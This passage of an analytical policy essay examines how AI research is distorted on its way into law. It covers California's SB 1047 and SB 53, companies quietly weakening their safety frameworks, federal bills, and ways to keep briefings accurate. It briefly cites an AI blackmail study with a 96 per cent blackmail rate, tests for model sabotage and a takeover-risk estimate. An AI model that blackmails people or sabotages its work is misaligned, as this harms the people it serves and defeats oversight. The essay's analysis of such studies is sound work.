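| Developers must prove that their models are safe | "Reasonable assurance", which "does not mean full certainty" | False | "Reasonable care" |
| The bill covers fine-tuning at any cost | Fine-tuning a covered model counts from 3 × 10^25 operations, with no minimum cost | Literally true, but misleading about startups | A minimum cost of $10 million |
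| The shutdown duty would kill open-source AI | One clause covers "a covered model" without limiting it to models the developer controls | Arguable | Only models the developer controls |

The claim about jail came from Y Combinator, which funds and trains startups. It wrote that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener replied on 1 July in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024) that perjury requires an intentional lie. The July version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) supports him, because the certificate had to assess the risk that the company's safety plan was insufficient. An officer who admitted uncertainty and turned out to be wrong would not have lied.

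Andreessen Horowitz made a narrower claim than Y Combinator. Its *SB 1047 what you need to know with Anjney Midha* warned that misrepresenting a model's capabilities to the new state agency could lead to jail for perjury. This is accurate if the misrepresentation is deliberate, a condition that Y Combinator's version omits.

Some technical experts also misread the bill. Researchers at Caltech objected that it was "virtually impossible" to guarantee a model's safety, according to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024). They were right about the science, but the bill did not require a guarantee. They had misunderstood a legal term, and a conversation with a lawyer could have corrected the mistake. Researchers who write about bills need to know enough law to discuss it with lawyers, just as legislators need to know enough about AI to discuss it with researchers.

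The claim about startups is harder to judge. Andreessen Horowitz said the bill applied to fine-tuning "regardless of training costs". Brookings called this a misreading, but the firm was literally correct, because the July text set no minimum cost for fine-tuning. Still, the requirement of 3 × 10^25 operations excluded nearly everyone. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price of $70 million for 10^26 operations, that much compute would have cost about $21 million, far more than a typical startup spends on adapting a model. Cheaper chips would have lowered that figure over time, which is a good reason for the $10 million minimum that legislators added in August.

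Several House Democrats also mistakenly claimed that the bill would require developers to follow testing guidance that the standards agency NIST had not yet written. *Setting the Record Straight*, a rebuttal published by the bill's supporters, denied this and pointed out that NIST had released guidance that July. The bill required developers only to "consider" such guidance.

### Errors on the other side

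Wiener's letter also contains mistakes. He wrote that the bill covered only models costing over $100 million to train, which omits the fine-tuning clause he mentions elsewhere in the letter. He also wrote that the Attorney General could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs". But the 3 July text allowed a civil penalty for any failure to comply, whether or not harm followed. Brookings likewise reports that, until the August amendments, the bill allowed suits over negligent practices before any harm occurred.

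Opponents' mistakes made the bill look harsher, while Wiener's made it look milder. Each side's interests explain this pattern better than misunderstanding does. Wiener says Y Combinator was among the first organisations he consulted in 2023, so it had plenty of opportunity to ask what the bill meant. The evidence is limited, because Brookings and Wiener collected only opponents' errors, and nobody has searched supporters' statements as carefully. The pattern also does not show that anyone lied, since people who dislike a bill may read it carelessly and believe the worst interpretation.

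The false claims affected the bill's text. Brookings thinks the misreading of "reasonable assurance" probably contributed to the term's removal. It also thinks the replacement gives developers more legal certainty but is somewhat less rigorous. It expected removing the perjury clause to matter little, because prosecutors rarely win perjury cases.

The most important amendment, which Anthropic requested, allowed the Attorney General to sue developers only once critical harm had occurred or was imminent. Brookings judged that this significantly reduced the protection the bill offered. Anthropic may have had good reasons, and it got the change by bargaining openly over what the law should do, without relying on a false claim. In this case, interest seems to have changed the law more than misunderstanding did.

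### The veto and the working group

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large one. He did not mention jail, proof of safety or open-source models.

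Newsom's first objection, that small models can also be dangerous, has support in research, including Hooker's work on compute thresholds. His second, that the bill covered large models whatever their use, is partly fair. But the bill's duties concerned catastrophic harms, so a company using a large model to sort email would not have needed a safety plan for that use. The two objections also support different changes to the law. If small models are dangerous, it should cover more developers, but Newsom also worried about restricting innovation.

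When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that it regulated only the biggest models. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same compute threshold. The public reasons in a veto message may differ from the arguments that persuaded the governor.

Newsom had asked for an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, and he convened a group of experts to advise on the next step. Its leaders were Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Li, who had opposed SB 1047. They published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025.

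The group based its advice on empirical research, historical analysis, and modelling and simulations. Many people would take the governor's words to mean a narrower kind of evidence, but nobody can yet observe a catastrophe caused by a future model. The group stated its sources openly, so it did not distort the request, and in effect it answered by explaining what evidence could exist.

The report followed the principle "trust but verify". It recommended that developers tell the public more about their safety practices and report serious incidents, that whistleblowers have legal protection, and that outsiders be able to assess companies' claims.

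### What SB 53 kept

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they handle catastrophic risks, and to comply with it. The act also provides for incident reports and protects whistleblowers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as a pared-down successor to SB 1047, without the shutdown requirement.

Legislators removed a yearly outside audit from a draft of SB 53 before the final vote. *SB 1047*, an analysis of the earlier bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, had proposed yearly audits from 2028, and the text the California Legislature passed in August 2024 moved the start to 2026. In July 2026, the committee noted that California had still not enacted any requirement for independent AI audits.

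Legislators also dropped a clause that would have let the Attorney General write further rules. Instead, the state's Department of Technology recommends changes to the legislature. Under SB 1047, an agency would have updated the definition of a covered model every year from 2027. Legislators now have more control over what the law means, but they will have to pass another bill whenever a technical definition goes out of date.

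The working group's report partly succeeded in carrying expert advice into law, since legislators kept its advice on disclosure but weakened its advice on verification. They could have understood the report and still made these choices, because disclosure costs companies less than an outside audit and was easier for both sides to accept after the veto.

### How companies influence policy

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) examines how companies usually influence AI policy, which the history of one bill can't show. It draws on 17 interviews from January and February 2024, when SB 1047 was starting through the legislature. Two were with current or former congressional staff, five with academics or other researchers, six with people from American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and four with experts at European and British organisations.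 One was a group interview, so slightly more than 17 people took part.

Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. The interviewer showed the experts a list of ways companies might influence policy, invited them to add others, and asked which mattered most. The researchers then counted the interviews in which experts considered each one important.

| Channel of influence | Interviews | What it means |
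|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steering officials towards certain problems or solutions |
| Advocacy | 13 | Meetings, events and lobbying |
| Academic capture | 10 | Shaping research through funding and collaboration |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding some facts and promoting others |
| Status | 7 | Using the prestige of technical experts and executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Influencing officials through the press |

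Agenda-setting, the most common answer, doesn't require a false statement. A company can invite officials to a workshop on deepfakes, describe the research accurately, and leave them with little time to consider military uses. One former congressional staffer told the researchers that companies prefer to fight "in the technical weeds", where they know more than anyone else. Comparing a paper with a statute would miss this influence, because everything in the statute might be accurate.

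The same staffer thought that technical advisers in Congress sometimes make the strictest forms of regulation less likely, perhaps because the advisers spot unworkable clauses or because they absorb the industry's assumptions. The interview doesn't establish which, but the staffer's view is a reason to doubt that more technical staff would simply improve the law.

Wei and colleagues did not interview anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. This made sense for a study of hidden influence, but it left out the people who could best explain the companies' aims. Showing the experts a list probably also prompted some of their answers. The counts measure how often experts thought a channel mattered, so they don't show that agenda-setting has twice as much effect as status. Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy, although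 many worried about the industry's influence.

### The charge of regulatory capture

In the study, regulatory capture means that industry influence leads to a policy that harms the public interest. A company's support for a law is therefore not capture if the law is good for the public. In the older economic theory, established firms ask for strict rules to keep competitors out. Later research also covers firms that persuade governments to regulate too little.

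Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. In November 2026, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg*. Sacks was using the term in its older sense.

The suspicion has some basis. Anthropic obtained an important change to SB 1047, and its own framework closely resembles the Massachusetts amendment on evaluators. A large developer that already tests its models also has less to lose from compulsory testing than a rival that doesn't. One expert told Wei's team that large companies may want their existing practices made law so that competitors must meet the same standard.

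Another expert replied that barriers to entry hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars, because small companies can't compete anyway. This is a reasonable answer for laws with high thresholds, but it does little to reassure a well-funded newcomer. A third expert doubted that AI companies wanted to block rivals, since the companies had not yet commercialised their products successfully, an argument that was plausible in early 2024 but no longer is.

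Only three of the 17 interviews touched on companies using regulation against competitors. Most of the experts were more worried that companies would get weak rules or no rules. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) likewise warns that the companies' influence over regulation threatens the rule of law. Two politicians could therefore agree that regulatory capture is a serious problem, while one wants fewer rules and the other wants stricter ones.

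An accusation of regulatory capture can also serve a company's interests. *Reverse regulatory capture* gives that name to the tactic of complaining about capture to defeat a regulation. Wei and colleagues include Andreessen Horowitz among the businesses whose accusations seemed to serve their own interests. A self-serving accusation may still be correct, so the speaker's motive is a poor guide to whether a clause is sound.

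Safety advocates face a similar charge. A press release from Wiener's office lists the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as a co-sponsor of SB 1047 and includes the group's criticism of the veto. Openly sponsoring a bill is normal in California lawmaking, and readers could see who backed this one. Concern about advocates is more justified when a legislator doesn't know who drafted a clause or who pays an adviser. In each case, it is useful to ask which clause benefits the sponsor and whether the public benefits as well.

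### When a law refers to a company's document

SB 53 also lets companies influence their legal duties after the vote, because it requires large developers to comply with their own published frameworks, which they can revise. For example, a company might promise to pause a release if its model passes three of ten tests of whether it can help with biological weapons. If the company later raises the number to six, its duty weakens without any change to the statute.

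Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, examined how easily an outsider could notice such changes. He collected 43 versions of safety frameworks published by 12 developers, and the companies' explanations of their revisions. He traced 710 commitments across 12 pairs of versions, looking for material changes, such as a different threshold or a shift from "must" to "may". For eight of the pairs, the company had published some explanation.

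Those eight pairs contained 392 material changes. The explanation did not mention 118 of them at all. In another 134 cases it named the commitment or its general category but didn't tell readers how it had changed. Zhu therefore gives two rates:

strict rate = (118 + 134) / 392 ≈ 64 per cent

lenient rate = 118 / 392 ≈ 30 per cent

Google DeepMind, for example, used to describe one of its thresholds as AI that speeds up research substantially compared with 2020–2024 rates, such as by doubling the pace. A later version compared progress with "historical rates" and omitted the doubling. The company announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels, but an auditor would find the new threshold much harder to apply.

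Of the changes to existing commitments, 75 per cent weakened, removed or relocated them. This figure is easy to misquote because it leaves out 173 new commitments. With those included, these three kinds of change made up about 48 per cent of all material changes. Commitments differ in importance, so neither percentage shows whether the frameworks became weaker overall.

The companies were also less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. On the strict measure, their explanations failed to identify 70 per cent of weakened commitments and 52 per cent of strengthened ones. Zhu suggests that the staff who write a changelog may not know about everything their colleagues changed, but that should hide both kinds of change about equally. Zhu's other possible reason, that organisations describe what they add more readily than what they loosen, fits the results better. Zhu does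 not infer that anyone meant to conceal a change, and the staff may just have been enthusiastic about the new parts.

A significant weakness of the measurements is that Zhu used Anthropic's Claude models both to do the first coding and to check it, and no other person coded the changes independently. The models agreed well on whether a commitment had changed, but less well on whether a vague explanation counted as announcing it. The lenient rate avoids much of that problem, and even by that rate, readers who relied on the companies' explanations would have missed three changes in ten.

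California requires a company that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The European code requires a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed. A company can satisfy either requirement with a sentence about making its safeguards more flexible, without identifying the commitments it loosened. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change and state whether it strengthens or weakens the framework. Anthropic already publishes marked-up versions for most revisions of its main framework, but it did not publish one for the largest revision, which contained 86 material changes.

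A published list would help an auditor judge the company against its earlier promises as well as its current ones, but the company could still make weak promises because SB 53 largely avoids setting a minimum for them.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, defends this approach as a way to obtain evidence. Companies know most about their models, so the law lets them design their own precautions and requires them to disclose information that can inform later policy. The report says how well this works will depend on several choices, including which companies the law covers, how detailed their frameworks must be, and how officials sort incident reports. It also concludes that California needs better arrangements for evaluating models.

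The missing audit matters most in these choices. If officials accept a vague framework, they will have little to compare an incident report with, but if they ask for more detail, companies may promise less. Singer and colleagues consider the law a first step, and New York and Illinois have already adopted similar frameworks.

The Carnegie report also illustrates how small the field is. Cuéllar, who helped lead the governor's working group, co-wrote it and now works at Anthropic. Dean Ball, who advised on the report, has joined OpenAI. The report discloses both moves and states that the work came first, so they don't show that either company influenced the advice. Experts in Wei's study had predicted that companies would increasingly hire people who knew the new rules, and officials may find it hard to get advice from people who have never worked in the industry and won't later.

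### Three federal proposals

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three major frontier AI bills, none of which had become law. Transformer compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws. Each also depends on a technical concept that the regulator would have to measure.

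Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, but the government could still block a model it considered dangerous. An agency can test for some dangerous abilities, such as finding software flaws or helping a novice with a laboratory task, though a model's failure at these tasks would be weak evidence that it is safe. The agency would also have to decide how much ability is too much, which no test can determine. Without a published standard, companies could learn the limit only from the agency's decisions.

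Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get an agency's approval before releasing an advanced model. "Advanced" is easier to measure if the agency uses a proxy such as training compute. If the word means "as capable as the best current models", the agency must test both the new model and its rivals, and repeat the comparison as better models appear. With either definition, the agency would know which models to examine, but it would still need reliable tests to decide which ones to approve.

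The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. It would also place government evaluators inside companies, where they would at least have direct access to the models. But measuring a rate of growth requires two accurate measurements on a stable scale. METR's time horizon is one of the few scales available, and the upper end of its 95 per cent interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was about 11 times the lower end. That gap is roughly three and a half doublings, or about two years of progress at METR's original estimate of seven months per doubling.

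An agency could use such a scale to follow the trend across many models over several years, but not to tell reliably whether one company's new model had exceeded a limit on growth since the last release. It could limit the growth of training compute much more precisely, but a company could then comply while improving its models through better methods. Most of the draft's measures would also not take effect for 18 months. If METR's original trend continued, time horizons would grow about sixfold in that period, so any limit that Congress based on current models would be badly out of date before the agency could enforce it.

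## Methods for reducing distortion and the evidence for them

Whichever of these bills passes, an agency will have to turn AI research into rules, and the conditions under which findings hold could be lost again in the process. To reduce this risk, governments can hire technical staff or publish successive drafts for comment, as the European Commission did with its code of practice. Several other methods target particular kinds of distortion. The evidence for most of them is thin, and much of it comes from outside AI.

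### Expert panels with a manager

A large expert report can go wrong where one specialist relies on another, as the *International AI Safety Report* did when it credited a single AI system with the combined score of seven systems. Two French research institutes employ managers to question the specialists and make them question one another. INSERM, the medical research institute, has published nearly 80 reviews this way since 1994, and INRA, the agricultural research institute, adopted the method in the early 2000s. A public authority poses a question, and the managers assemble a panel of scientists. Each reviews the literature in one discipline, presents it to the others and writes a chapter. The managers then draft a joint summary.

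In interviews, seven managers and three scientific leads described how this worked on five panels on stress at work, diet, harm reduction among drug users, animal pain, and fruit and vegetables. Forty-six of the 119 panel members also answered a questionnaire. The managers had scientific training but did not do research on these subjects, so they needed something like interactional expertise.

They began by looking for scientists who had published on the exact subject, had time to do a new review and could accept a compromise, and they wanted rival schools of thought on the same panel. But the animal pain panel started with mostly livestock scientists, and publications from cognitive science came in so late that the panel had no time to work through the disagreement they caused.

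Some managers also gave every scientist the same form to fill in for each study, with boxes for details such as the country and the number of subjects. This directly addresses the loss of a finding's conditions, because people notice a blank box more easily than a missing clause. The managers asked scientists to justify leaving out a paper and rejected claims that rested on personal impressions. On one panel about eating habits, members felt that the French had given up regular meals, but studies found that 90 per cent still ate three meals a day.

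Two other members read each chapter, one from a nearby field and one from a distant field. Scientists commented more frankly on the managers' draft summary than on the chapters, apparently because they found it easier to criticise someone of lower status than a colleague.

Some of the managers' techniques could themselves distort a finding. When a scientist wanted to quit after eighteen months, one manager warned that people would wonder why the objection had come so late. Pressure like this can make a report look more unanimous than its panel was. When nobody would change their position, managers printed both interpretations, which describes the state of the research more accurately.

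The evidence for this comes from participants' recollections and their opinions of what worked. It includes no check of the finished reviews against the original papers or comparison with panels that lacked such a manager. It also doesn't settle how long interactional expertise takes to acquire. The managers learned by running panels, without spending a decade among one group of specialists, but much of what they learned was how to run a meeting. The main drawback is the time a review takes. Eighteen months may be tolerable for a review of animal pain, but a review of AI that took as long would describe models that few people still used.

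### Working out a rule in a sandbox

A panel can tell legislators what the research found, but companies and regulators still have to agree on what the resulting law requires. A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial in which they work this out on a real product. The EU AI Act requires every member state to set up at least one.

Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026), in *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes*, argue that sandboxes are useful mainly because the law's terms are still unsettled. For example, a small company that makes recruitment software might propose a way to test whether the software is robust enough. The regulator objects to part of the proposal, and after a few rounds they have a working definition of "robust". Deckenbrunnen and colleagues use the term "boundary negotiating artifact" for a document, model or process that supports such a discussion. Unlike a boundary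 object, which groups can keep interpreting in their own ways, such an artifact helps them agree on an interpretation.

The paper recommends that these tools combine a machine-readable record of the requirements and tests, separate views for different users, and a log of changes. It is conceptual and had no participants.

The method addresses words whose meaning changes between research and law, and it could expose a counterfeit boundary object early. *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making* (Landa-Oregi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that detects objects with 99 per cent accuracy. That accuracy may be acceptable for a security camera but not for a car that has to spot pedestrians. If the company and the regulator must each write down the accuracy they would accept, they will discover any disagreement before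 it becomes an enforcement case.

Landa-Oregi and colleagues built such a tool in three rounds. They first described the idea to ten people at a technology conference, and only the technical users really understood it. They then showed a prototype to 40 people at an AI festival in Cannes and to 60 in a workshop for regulators and European support bodies. The main complaint was that it still focused on technical testing. The third version added a form for describing a system's purpose and users, and checklists for products that need no technical tests. The team presented this version to 30 people at the next edition of the technology conference and showed it to another 40 there. They report that technical and non-technical users both received it well.

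Those numbers are audience sizes. The designers collected the feedback informally, analysed their own notes, and have not yet tried the tool in a working sandbox. It would be more informative to ask an engineer and a regulator separately what a given result allows the company to do, and count how often they agree. Giving regulators a separate, simpler screen also carries a risk, because whoever designs it decides which conditions to leave out. The method also takes a lot of work, because each product needs its own tests and thresholds.

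### One safety argument, two presentations

Executives and senior officials who decide whether to release a model also tend to get a simplified version. To explain why they think a model is safe, developers can write a safety case, a structured argument for a claim such as "deploying this system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined part of a case that a model cannot help with cyberattacks and asked how much confidence a reader should have in it.

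The part they examined has seven components. If the conclusion needs all seven and they are independent, the overall confidence is the product of the separate ones. With the same confidence p in each,

overall confidence = p⁷

An overall confidence of 95 per cent therefore requires a confidence in each of the seven steps of p = 0.95^(1/7), or about 99.3 per cent. If p is 90 per cent, overall confidence falls to about 48 per cent. A briefing could truthfully describe every step as "very likely" and still mislead an official about the overall confidence.

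Barrett and colleagues propose giving technical reviewers the detailed argument and executives a visual summary with four separate ratings: evidence quality, argument quality, degree of scientific agreement and numerical confidence. In their example, the numerical confidence is low, which they expect would rightly prompt questions. They also want "unacceptable risk" to be defined by a probability and an amount of damage, and they warn that a one-page version must stay true to the full argument.

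This method mainly preserves the degree of certainty. Barrett and colleagues recommend testing such visuals in a randomised trial with different groups of readers, but they did not run one. The numbers are also unreliable, since experts often have to guess the confidence in each component, and multiplying these guesses can understate confidence in a claim that several independent arguments support. Barrett and colleagues think the figures are more useful for comparing arguments than as absolute values.

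Some of their advice is questionable. They prefer "a 10 per cent chance of harm" to "a 90 per cent chance of no harm" because the positive wording may encourage people to take risks, but that means choosing words for their effect on the decision. Giving both versions would be more neutral. Someone also has to update both presentations whenever the argument changes.

### Purpose in the statute, number in the rules

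Legal drafters can make it harder to mistake a proxy for what it is meant to measure by putting the two in separate texts. The statute states the purpose, such as identifying models that could seriously help someone plan a cyberattack, and requires an agency to choose a measurable test and keep it up to date. When the test stops working, the agency can replace it without the legislature amending the statute.

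The AI Act is partly built in levels. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues describe general duties in the Act itself, more specific instruments such as implementing acts and technical standards below it, and software requirements and tests below those. Experience can lead to changes at each level.

The results in Europe are not very encouraging so far. The Commission can change the Act's compute threshold, but as of April 2026 it had not committed to a new number. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues found that it had also not yet adopted the sector-specific standards that companies need to apply the Act in practice. Delegation makes a quick update possible, but someone still has to work out a new threshold and persuade others to accept it.

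Accountability is weaker too. Voters can remove a legislator who supports a bad threshold, but few have heard of standards committees. The AI Office is part of the Commission and has no legal independence, yet it enforces the rules on general-purpose models, helps set standards and reports on how the rules are working. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues also warn that participants with more money and expertise can steer standards towards whatever is feasible or marketable, at the expense of fundamental rights.

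They also worry that detailed standards will fix an interpretation of the law before anyone knows whether it is a good one. They think some legal uncertainty is useful because it gives companies and regulators a reason to work out what the law should mean, though they accept that legislators should not leave requirements vague on purpose. Companies that could be fined for misinterpreting the law may see less benefit in the uncertainty.

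One possible compromise is for each technical threshold to expire after, say, two years unless the agency renews it and publishes its reasons. The agency would then have to defend the proxy regularly, but if it missed the deadline, there would be no threshold.

### Asking the original researchers

A method that takes much less work is to send the summary to the researchers before publishing it and ask whether it states the conditions, the measured quantity, the key words and the degree of certainty correctly. In principle, this could catch any unintentional distortion of a finding.

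The evidence that checking claims with the original researchers reduces distortion consists of individual cases. Ryan Greenblatt corrected an outdated estimate of takeover risk as soon as he saw it quoted. The team that won DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge would probably have spotted the confusion of one system with seven. ProPublica, if asked, might have restored the word "violent" to the Californian sentence about COMPAS. Better evidence would not be hard to get. Someone could send the original researchers a random half of the research claims in a set of draft briefings, then have outsiders count the errors that remained in each half.

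Researchers are not neutral judges of their own work, though, so the writer should keep the final say. Anthropic's post on its blackmail study opened with the five most striking results, and a company might use a request for corrections to soften criticism. Scientists can also misread legal terms, as researchers at Caltech did when they thought SB 1047 demanded a guarantee of safety, so the method works better for a summary of findings than for a draft clause. Getting a reply can take a week, which is too long for a staffer with a hearing the next morning.

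### Do officials use the details?

All these methods try to keep accurate information in front of officials, but experiments suggest that officials may not make much use of it.

Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, tested 400 people at the World Bank, the Inter-American Development Bank and their workshops. Only 21 per cent were policymakers, and the rest were researchers and aid agency staff. Participants estimated how much a programme, such as cash payments to families, would raise school enrolment. They then saw results from two hypothetical studies and gave a new estimate. Vivalt and Coville compared their answers with a standard rule for combining old and new information:

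new estimate = old estimate + k × (study result − old estimate)

k = old variance / (old variance + study variance)

Variance measures uncertainty. Suppose an official expects a gain of 3 percentage points, with a variance of 1, and a study reports 5. If the study's variance is also 1, k is 1/2, so the official should move halfway, to 4. If the study is less precise, with a variance of 4, k is 1/5, so the official should move only a fifth of the way, to 3.4.

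Vivalt and Coville found that participants changed their beliefs more than Bayes' rule allows when the news was good. Participants also paid too little attention to precision, although the direct test of this bias was significant in only one of three versions. In a simulation with six studies, a typical participant would end up believing that a programme was about 9 per cent more effective than the rule implies, and the range they were 95 per cent sure contained the truth would be 31 per cent too narrow. These biases did not differ significantly between policymakers and researchers. People did respond better to precision when they saw sample sizes instead of confidence intervals, which is an easy change to make in a briefing.

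Officials also respond weakly to how much a programme achieves. Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers’ Sensitivity to Program Impact*, asked American officials how much they would pay for hypothetical government programmes. When a programme's impact doubled, the officials valued it only 33 per cent more. The sample was 192 federal employees in 22 agencies, according to *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact*, a summary by OES, a US government evaluation office.

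Showing two programmes side by side, or converting the total cost into a yearly cost per person affected, raised that figure to about 53 per cent. Experience with evaluation made no difference, according to the World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?*, so hiring experienced people may not be enough. Officials can have good reasons, such as a fixed budget, not to pay double for double the impact, but those reasons don't explain why a clearer presentation would change their answers.

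The newest results are the most discouraging. In *What policymakers want*, Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026) showed 1,713 American local government employees pairs of hypothetical programmes on housing, crime or staff burnout and asked which, if any, they would recommend. The researchers varied 15 details of the programmes at random.

| Comparison | Increase in the chance of a recommendation |
|---|---|
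| Large effect, compared with none | 28 percentage points |
| Favourable politics, compared with unfavourable | 8.9 points |
| Low cost, compared with high | 5.7 points |
| Statistically significant result, compared with insignificant | 4.2 points |
| 5,000 people in the study, compared with 20 | 3.2 points |
| Randomised experiment, compared with a focus group | 2.2 points (not significant) |

A study even seemed more rigorous to participants when it reported a large effect. Large effects were also over 10 points more likely to win a recommendation when stated as percentage changes than as percentage points. In the housing scenario, where the eviction rate was 6 per cent, a fall of 1.5 percentage points is the same as a fall of 25 per cent. Only 0.7 per cent of the people Spohn and colleagues emailed took part, and 2.5 per cent of those participants held elected office, so the exact figures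 may not apply to legislators.

Vivalt and Coville studied development policy, and the other two experiments used ordinary government programmes, so none of the three concerns AI. In AI policy the striking number often measures a danger, such as a 96 per cent blackmail rate. If officials treat it as they treat a large benefit, they will trust it too much and pay little attention to how the researchers built the scenario, even when the briefing describes this. It would probably help to state the condition in the same phrase as the number, as in "54 of 63 planted flaws", so that anyone who repeats the number also repeats the condition.

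Some experimental evidence comes from AI policy itself, but it concerns attention. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff emailed about 7,300 American state legislators an invitation to a webinar on AI (*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, 2024). Some emails told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error, while others gave expert information or only described the organisation that sent them. Stories raised engagement by 30 per cent compared with the basic description and worked as well as expert information, which suggests that careful briefings have to compete with good anecdotes for attention. Engagement meant clicking a link, or registering for or attending the webinar, so the experiment doesn't show what anyone understood.

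### People who know the claim is wrong

Every method here depends on people wanting to be accurate. A clearer summary would not stop a lobbyist from telling a committee that tests ruled out sabotage when the lobbyist knows they could not. Declarations of interest can help inside a panel. One French manager recalled a scientist who kept quiet once colleagues knew of the scientist's link to an interest group. But anyone can write to a legislator without joining a panel.

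Written corrections leave a record that can help show a repeated misstatement was deliberate, but someone still has to act on that record. Andreessen Horowitz's claim that the industry had solved the black box problem apparently remains uncorrected with two governments.
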